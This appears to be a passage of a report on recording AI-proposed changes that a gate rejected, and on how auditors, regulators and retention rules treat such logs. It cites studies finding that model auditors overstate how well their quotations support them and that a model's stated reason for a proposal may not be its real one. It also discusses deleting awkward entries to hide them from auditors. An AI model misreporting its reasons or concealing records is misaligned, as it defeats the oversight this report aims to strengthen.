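To reproduce a decision, a program had to rerun the tests on the approved strategy and recheck whether the system should have adopted the version presented to it. Both steps needed a full set of inputs, so a single missing file prevented both. An auditor with only the final files could not retrace the tests or the authorisation, including in the 14 cases that ended in a refusal. The program reproduced all 14 refusals from the organised record. It did not ask the reviewing model to judge the strategies again, so these results confirm the tests and the authorisation but not the quality of the review.

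The gap between the organised and flat forms is partly due to the search tools. The auditor could make only 12 calls per record, and only the organised form let it fetch several types of evidence in one call. An auditor with more time would presumably have found more in the flat files. The final files also scored low partly because the scoring required items that this form left out. The experiment removed all the intermediate material at once, so it doesn't measure the loss from deleting rejected candidates alone.

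Another of Mao and colleagues' tests suggests that each entry should be clearly marked with its status. They gave a code-writing model a history of accepted, outdated and rejected decisions without saying which one was current. In 11 of 30 cases, the resulting program used an outdated or rejected value. This never happened when the model received only the accepted decision. A reader of the ledger could similarly mistake a rejected proposal for a current one if the rejection were recorded several files away.

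### What the record should contain

Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail that records every event in a common format. Each record includes the time, the system, the person or program responsible, the type of event, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. A free-form field holds the details, and hashes link the events. Human decisions get their own entries, with the decision's owner, reasons, scope and conditions. The system can also log when someone exports part of the trail, which would help an insurer trace who had seen a rejected rule.

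The format covers accepted changes better than rejected ones. It has three types of decision event: an approval, a waiver of a normal control, and an attestation (a formal statement, for example that a dataset's licence permits its use), but none for a rejection. If the insurer used the format unchanged, entry 47 might appear as a test result with no approval after it. An auditor could not tell whether someone had rejected the rule, forgotten it or not yet reached it. The format allows new event types and extra requirements for particular uses, so the insurer could add a rejection event and require every proposal to end in a recorded decision.

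*From Candidate Admission to Task-Level Return* recommends an "evidence vector", which treats accepted and rejected candidates alike. It keeps:

- the identity of each task, candidate and source, with the reason for any rejection
- the conditions of the test and how it ended, including failures with an unknown cause
- the version of the independent tests, and the checks that those tests themselves work
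- which candidate the system finally returned, or that it returned none
- labels that claim no more than the test established, such as "completed its own tests" rather than "correct".

The study's results show why a rejection needs this much context. Two language models wrote short programs and tests for those programs. A screen admitted a program if it had the required structure and passed the model's own tests. The researchers then ran a larger, independent set of tests on every readable program, including the rejected ones.

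On the first set of tasks, the screen rejected 48 of 128 attempts by one model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Five of the 48 were in an invalid format, and the other 43 passed the independent tests. The screen admitted all four readable programs that failed those tests. A ledger that stored only "rejected" would have made the screen look strict without revealing these mistakes.

Many of the rejections came from the way the screen ran the programs. The models' tests often tried to import the program from a named file, but the prompt hadn't given a name and no such file existed. When the researchers supplied the missing name, the screen admitted 20 of the 43 programs. On a second set of tasks, the same change led the screen to admit 14 good programs and one bad one.

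The researchers also took 54 programs, from both models, that had passed the independent tests but failed the model's own tests, and replaced each with a known reference solution. The screen still rejected 53 of the reference solutions. In one case, the model's test added up the capital letters in a piece of text and included a letter that wasn't there. In two others, the tests required two different answers to the same question. To find such faults, an auditor needs the program, the tests, and the conditions in which the tests ran.

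| What an auditor might want to know | Ojewale and colleagues' audit trail | Evidence vector |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the decision, and why | Yes for approvals, waivers and attestations, with no event for rejections | Reason for rejection, but not who decided |
| What the gate tested | Results, data and known limitations | Test conditions, test version and checks on the tests |
| Whether a test ended without a clear result | No separate category | Kept as unknown |
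| Why the model made the proposal | No set field | No set field |

An insurer could combine the two, taking the responsible person's identity from the audit trail and the test details from the evidence vector. It would still have to add the hypothesis, and the measured effect of each accepted rule, which the Notary's ledger also lacked.

### When a rejection goes out of date

Entry 47 will always be evidence of what happened on 3 June, but whether the same rule would fail today depends on how much has changed since then.

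In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) measured how long one kind of audit result lasts. Facchini asked language models whether to invest in a start-up, and how much, varying only the founder's name, gender and university. The test ran in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026 and used 248,400 model calls.

A year later, only one of the four original models, a dated version of GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name and through the same service. The prompts were identical, character for character. In 2025, the model invested on average 0.47 standard deviations more in founders from elite universities. By September 2026, that difference had fallen to 0.37, and an advantage of 0.30 for founders with French names had disappeared. The nine effects that Facchini measured had changed significantly as a group, but no single change remained significant under the stricter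 correction, which allowed for the small number of founder names. The study is therefore stronger evidence of a change in the overall pattern than of a change in any particular bias.

Facchini could not establish the cause because the 2025 records did not include the model version. The provider might have replaced the model or changed how it ran. Later records did include the version name, but Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite universities rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks while that name stayed the same. Each model had only one repeat run, so the increase could have been ordinary variation between runs.

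When a provider offered a successor to a retired model, the old model's results poorly predicted the details of the new one's. DeepSeek's earlier model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and the gap grew to 33 points with its successor. But among founders who received money, the difference between the two groups' average amounts fell from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who remeasured only the amounts would have concluded that the bias had shrunk.

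Some findings did carry over. Every model favoured founders from elite universities in all sixteen runs of the original pitch. An old result can therefore be a good reason to check a new model for the same problem, even when the exact figures no longer apply.

Facchini studied audits of bias, not rejected proposals, so applying this to the ledger takes some care. If the insurer replaces only its proposer, June's verdict still stands, because the rule routes claims the same way regardless of which proposer wrote it. But the old rejection rate may not predict how often the new proposer's rules will be rejected. If a language model reads the claim forms before the rules apply, or judges proposals at the gate, changing that model could reverse the verdict on the same rule.

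New data can also overturn a rejection. The harm to tenants in entry 47 came from 100 old claims, and a change in policy terms or building repairs might reduce it. A change to the gate can have the same effect, as it did when 34 good programs were admitted under new test conditions.

The insurer could have a program compare the model versions, data and gate in each entry with those now in use. If any differ, the program would mark the entry "conditions changed" in the auditors' view without altering the original text. Scheduled reviews alone would not be enough, because a provider can change a model at any time. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and announced this in its online changelog. Facchini found stated notice periods ranging from none to six months. In both cases where stated and actual notice could be compared, the provider gave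 less notice than it had stated. Facchini recommends using a fixed model version where one exists, recording which model answered each request, and repeating the audit whenever a provider announces a change.

### The model's stated reason

The hypothesis in entry 47 is that small claims from long-standing customers rarely need an adjuster. This is a statement about customers, but it also implies a reason why the model suggested the rule, and the two need different checks.

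The hypothesis about customers is easy to test. The insurer can take the 400 claims the model read in May, select those under £1,500 from customers of at least three years, and count how many needed an adjuster. If 40% did, the hypothesis is wrong, whatever the model's reason for writing it.

Finding the cause of the proposal is harder. The insurer could run the same proposer many times on the May sample, with and without the long-standing customers' claims. If it suggests the rule equally often in both cases, those claims probably weren't the reason, just as the failed tasks that models cited in *Visible but Not Avoided* probably weren't. If the insurer's rates differ, the claims had some influence, but the model might have used them in a way unrelated to its explanation. A ledger alone cannot settle the question because, as Ojewale and colleagues point out, an audit trail establishes the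 order of events without showing that one caused another.

Automated auditors are likely to give these explanations too much weight. Dai and colleagues asked their three model readers to quote the passages that supported each answer, then used a program to identify who had written each passage. The program traced 69% of Claude's quotations, 41% of Gemini's and 48% of DeepSeek's to something other than the agent's own words. The models' own estimates of these shares were higher by 18, 55 and 46 percentage points, respectively.

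An independent log does not solve this problem, because it can confirm only that the model wrote the hypothesis. The insurer could label the field "model's stated reason, unchecked" and add the result of any later check beside it, with the checker's name.

### Whether anyone will read it

Organisations collect many logs that nobody reads, and a record of rejected proposals could become another. The risk is small for the insurer, because one proposal a month makes twelve entries a year, which a person could read in an afternoon. It is greater for a research loop that makes hundreds of attempts in two days. Ojewale and colleagues expect millions of records when an audit trail covers every use of a model, and they call for tools that summarise the records and pick out anomalies.

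A random sample can reveal common faults with little work. If 10% of rejections rest on a faulty test, a sample of 30 will include at least one of them about 96% of the time. If the reader recognises only half of the faults, roughly the rate at which Claude and DeepSeek detected alterations, the chance of finding one drops to about 79%. If only 1% of rejections are faulty, even a reader who recognises every fault will find one in only about 26% of samples. These figures are calculations, because none of the studies tested sampling on real logs. A sample also cannot include an entry that the system never wrote, so finding omissions still requires comparing the log with a second record.

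Ordinary code should make that comparison, because it can check every entry. In most tests, giving model readers the outside log hardly changed how often they named the fault, and Dai and colleagues did not ask them to use it to look for alterations. Models are more useful for explaining what happened in a run, and for finding files when the record has an index. A person could then read the entries the code flags, plus a random sample of the rest, and check the model's summaries against the original files.

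Nobody has yet shown that auditors with such a ledger catch more problems than auditors without one. The readers in these experiments were mostly language models, and the human readers were volunteers looking at short programming tasks. Ojewale and colleagues showed that their software can record events, but did not try it with auditors. They suggest studying how auditors and regulators use audit trails, and running field experiments to test whether people behave differently when a trail exists.

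## What laws and professional standards require

EU, US and UK rules on AI, medical devices and bank models regulate the changes an organisation makes, but they impose no general duty to keep a record of every change it rejected. The rules differ on whether the deployed system must stay fixed between approvals.

The insurer falls outside most of these rules, though it can still borrow ideas from them. Annex III of the EU AI Act lists insurance as a high-risk use only for risk assessment and pricing in life and health cover, and the UK's guidance on bank models excludes insurers. The insurer must still comply with privacy law and with court rules on disclosing documents, which account for much of the cost of keeping everything.

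### The EU AI Act

The Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk AI systems. These include safety components of regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I) and systems used for tasks such as recruitment or credit scoring (Annex III).

These duties do not yet apply as of December 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, partly because the technical standards were late. A system already in service on the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. A rejected proposal therefore cannot bring an older system under the Act, although an accepted one could if it changes the design significantly.

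The Act allows a deployed system to change. The provider needs a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, only after a "substantial modification". The legal definition, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page, is a change that the first assessment did not plan for and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in use, myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4* says changes are not substantial if the provider specified them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

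Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with an AI system, and a language model proposes a change to the system each month. The bank could describe in advance which parts may change and which limits the gate enforces. It is unclear whether a frozen system that receives monthly updates "continues to learn" under the Act, but the general definition excludes planned changes, so the bank would have a good argument either way. Using the system to screen tenants instead of borrowers would change its purpose, so it would not be a routine update even if it passed the gate.

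The Act's duties on records and oversight cover different things:

| Provision | What it covers | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 12 and 19 | Automatic logs of events in the running system | Six months, unless other law provides otherwise |
| Articles 11 and 18, Annex IV | Documents on the system's design, testing and changes | Ten years after the system goes on the market or into service |
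| Article 14 | People's ability to understand, override and stop the system in use | None of its own |

Article 12 logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, the article lists minimum contents, including the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results. For other systems, as appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out, the Act does not specify what data to record. The bank's log might show that version 12 gave an applicant a score of 640 at 10:32. A rejected proposal to change version 12 is part of the system's development, so it would not normally appear in that log. The case for logging proposals as events would be stronger if the proposer ran inside the product and made suggestions while customers were using it.

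Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives a six-month minimum for keeping logs under the provider's control. This minimum is subject to other law, particularly on personal data.

Technical documentation is the more natural place for rejected proposals. Under the European Commission's *Annex IV*, it must identify the system's version and show how that version relates to earlier ones. It must also explain the main design choices and describe relevant changes made during the system's life. A rejected proposal may help explain a design choice, but it is not a change to the system.

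The Act (European Parliament and Council, 2024) requires test logs and "all test reports", dated and signed by the people responsible, but "all test reports" can be read narrowly or broadly. Suppose the bank tested 20 candidates and deployed one. On a narrow reading, the documentation describes the deployed system, so it needs only that candidate's reports. On a broad reading, it also needs the reports on the other 19, because those tests were part of the procedure that produced the system, and an assessor could then see how many candidates the bank tested. The narrow reading fits the annex's purpose, which is to describe a particular system, and a provider could reasonably adopt it until a court or regulator decides otherwise.

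Human oversight under Article 14 concerns the system's outputs, as when a loan officer overrides a score. Rejecting a proposed change to the scoring system doesn't count, so the bank can't satisfy Article 14 just by having a person approve each update.

### Medical devices and medicines

The FDA's early clearances of AI devices were for locked algorithms, but a manufacturer can now obtain permission for a series of changes in advance. The agency issued the current version of its guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. An earlier version, FDA (2024), sets out the three parts of a plan:

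- the modifications that the manufacturer intends to make
- the methods for developing, validating and implementing them
- an assessment of their impact.

The FDA reviews the plan with the device. According to Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the manufacturer can then make the covered changes without a new submission for each.

Suppose a device marks possible fractures on X-rays, and its plan allows retraining on images from new scanners if the software still finds at least 95% of fractures in a test set. A retrained version that finds 93% fails, so the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. The plan's three parts do not include a register of rejected modifications, but the 93% result would be useful evidence that the manufacturer applied its own test.

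The plan has to describe modifications beforehand, so a language model that can suggest anything fits this arrangement poorly. The manufacturer could restrict the model to listed types of change, much as Zhang's trading loop restricts proposals to an approved vocabulary. Making any other change might then require a new submission.

The EU's draft Annex 22, which would form part of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice, is stricter about AI in the manufacture of medicines. The draft covers static models, whose parameters stay fixed during use, according to European Pharmaceutical Review. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the draft ruled out adaptive and probabilistic models, including large language models, for critical manufacturing uses.

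Annex 22 was still not final in the autumn of 2026. The public consultation ended on 7 October 2025, and the European Medicines Agency planned a workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026 as it reconsidered the restriction on generative AI. IntuitionLabs (2026), a company that sells AI services to drug makers, found no adopted version in August. Its guide, *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), still presented the text as a draft after an update on 19 October.

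If the final text keeps the restriction, a manufacturer could not let a model that inspects vials learn during production. It might still use a language model to suggest a new version, test that version offline and deploy it as another frozen model. The final text would need to settle whether drafting such a change counts as a critical use. The restriction also does not specify what the manufacturer should do with versions that fail.

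### Bank models

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Under the new guidance, developers may compare alternative assumptions and methods when they test a model. Validators assess and document the main modelling choices, and may compare the model with others. Banks commonly keep an inventory of models in use or under development, but the guidance does not call for them to keep rejected alternatives.

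It is also unenforceable, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for failing to follow it. It excludes generative and agentic AI, as well as fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. If a bank used a language model to propose changes to forty simple lending rules, both the model and the rules could fall outside it, though the bank's general risk management would still have to cover them. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the three agencies, announced plans to seek public comments on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

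The UK guidance comes closer to covering rejected proposals. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), in effect since May 2024, applies to banks that use their own approved models to calculate how much capital they need. These banks should keep an inventory of models that are in use, under development for implementation, or decommissioned. According to a footnote, the reasons for retiring a model could improve later ones, and the retired model could be brought back as a challenger for comparison. The regulator therefore sees value in something like feedback use for retired models.

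A candidate that the bank rejects before use fits none of the three categories once work on it stops. Under the guidance, the bank should have clear criteria for choosing between candidates and, where practicable, should compare a model with available challengers. Its documentation should allow an independent expert to replicate the model's results. An expert checking the choice between candidates would also need the rejected candidates' results, but the guidance doesn't explicitly require the bank to keep them.

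Models may change in use if the bank tests material changes, including small ones that add up. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025) recommends tracking the cumulative effect of minor changes. The insurer's gate would benefit from the same check, since it lets small losses for tenants add up. The slides also warn that checking an adaptive model every six months may be too infrequent, and suggest having an approved fallback ready.

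Unlike the US agencies, the UK regulator asks banks to consider applying the guidance to complex rule-based systems that materially affect business decisions. Generative AI is still difficult to fit into the guidance. In the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), several participants from regulated firms expected their traditional validation methods to become unsustainable as generative AI spreads. Most participants saw no need yet for detailed AI-specific rules.

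### Where the rules are silent

| Rules | Status in late 2026 | Can the deployed system change between approvals? | Must the organisation keep rejected changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with high-risk duties from December 2027 | Yes, if the change is planned or not substantial | No explicit duty, but "all test reports" is open to argument |
| FDA change control plans | Final guidance | Yes, within the plan | No register among the plan's three parts |
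| Draft Annex 22 | Not final in October | Not by learning during critical use | Not settled by the restriction to static models |
| US bank guidance | Current but unenforceable | Yes, with validation and monitoring suited to the risk | No stated duty |
| UK bank guidance | In effect | Yes, with tests of material changes | Records of retired models, but no stated duty for unused candidates |

These rules also don't specify whether a proposer may read its rejected proposals. An organisation that chooses audit-only retention therefore can't present it as a legal requirement and has to justify it by the quality of the evidence or the protection of the holdout.

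### The costs of keeping everything

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK version, an organisation may use only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and may keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. The insurer's proposer reads about 400 claims a month, so storing every prompt in full would add about 4,800 claims a year to the ledger, many with names, addresses and details of people's homes. Auditing is a legitimate purpose, but an auditor doesn't need claimants' names to check the accuracy figures in entry 47.

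Customers can ask for a copy of their data, so the insurer would have to search the ledger too. In some circumstances they can also have the data erased, and the insurer can't refuse on the grounds that the ledger is append-only. The GDPR allows an organisation to keep data it needs for legal claims or to meet a legal obligation, but that would rarely justify keeping every insurance claim the model read.

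Testing for discrimination can require more sensitive data, such as data on ethnicity or health. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act let organisations use such data to detect and correct bias in more circumstances, under the safeguards that already applied to high-risk systems. Under one of these safeguards, organisations must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. Storing the test cases in a ledger indefinitely would breach this requirement.

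Rejected proposals can also expose business secrets. If the model suggests skipping the fraud check for customers with fewer than three claims a year, a fraudster who reads the leaked entry learns where the insurer's threshold may be. The independent log that protects against omissions holds a second copy that must be secured, and an outside model provider may hold a third. Deleting an entry from the ledger does not delete those copies, so the insurer's contracts and procedures have to cover them.

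Lawsuits create a different risk, because a rejected fix may show that the organisation knew about a problem. Suppose that in August the model proposes sending all leaks in flats to a specialist, on the grounds that the current rules miss water spreading between floors. The gate rejects the rule because it would overload the specialists. The next year, a ceiling collapses after a claim goes through fast payment. The tenant's lawyer could use the August entry to argue that the insurer knew of the danger and did not change the rules.

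In an English court, standard disclosure includes documents that harm a party's own case. US courts can require a party to hand over relevant material if the request is proportionate to the needs of the case. A court may limit who sees confidential material, but a party cannot withhold material just because it is embarrassing, and lawyer-client privilege is unlikely to cover a routine business log. US evidence rules stop a claimant from using a repair made after an accident to prove negligence, but that protection would not normally cover a fix that the organisation considered and rejected before the accident.

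The same entry could also help the insurer explain its decision if it records that the August rule would have delayed urgent claims by nine days. If the entry gives no reason, like a denial in epicprod, the insurer has a record of the accusation but no answer to it. Even if the model was wrong about the danger, the insurer would still have to explain why nobody checked. Someone should therefore read any proposal that alleges harm to customers and record what they did about it.

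### Why deleting only the awkward entries is worse

If an organisation keeps only the rejections that make it look careful, gaps in the numbering, a broken hash chain or a provider's copy could reveal that it deleted the rest. A court or auditor would then have reason to doubt the entries that remain.

Deletion can also break the law. English procedure requires parties to preserve relevant documents once they contemplate litigation, even if a retention policy would normally delete them. In US federal courts, if a party destroys electronic evidence to keep it from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to presume that the lost evidence was unfavourable to that party. The 2026 amendments to the EU's AI Act provide for fines when the AI Office requests information about a system it supervises and receives an incomplete or misleading reply.

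Selective deletion also hides some of the attempts behind the accepted rules. Deleting entries on a schedule set before any dispute is different because the schedule does not depend on what an entry reveals.

### Retention rules that could work

The insurer can meet most of these demands by storing personal data separately from the ledger and deleting them sooner. Entry 47 already does part of this, since it contains a hash of the May claims file instead of the claims. But an ordinary hash does not protect short pieces of personal data, because someone could hash every possible policy number and look for a match.

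A long random number, called a salt, prevents this. Let r be the personal data connected with an entry and s the salt. The ledger stores only

d = H(r, s)

where H is the hash function used for the chain. The insurer keeps r and s in separate storage. While both exist, an auditor can recompute d and confirm that nobody has altered the data. When the period ends, the insurer erases r and s. The chain stays valid because it was built from d, and without the salt nobody can test a guess about the customer. The insurer then adds an entry stating what it erased, when, under which rule and on whose authority.

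A schedule for the insurer might look like this:

| Material | Suggested period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal, hypothesis, decision, reason and test totals | Seven years after the insurer replaces the rules that the proposal would have changed | Customers in England generally have six years to sue for breach of contract |
| Candidate rule set and gate program | The same | Auditors can retest the candidate on newer claims |
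| Claims read by the proposer or used by the gate | Until the annual audit is complete, or until the gate stops using them if later | Auditors can rerun the original test before the data go |
| Full prompts and replies | One year, with personal details removed where possible | Long enough to investigate faults in the recording |
| Anything relevant to an actual or expected dispute | Until the legal team releases it | The duty to preserve evidence overrides the schedule |

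These periods are illustrations, and a provider of a high-risk system under the AI Act would need to keep its technical documentation for ten years. The first period starts when the old rules go out of use, because a rejected fix remains relevant for as long as customers are exposed to the problem it addressed. Once the claims are erased after the annual audit, nobody can rerun the original test, and auditors have to rely on the recorded totals.

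Accepted and rejected proposals need the same retention period. If rejected proposals were deleted after one year and accepted ones after seven, an auditor looking back after five years would find only accepted proposals for the first four.
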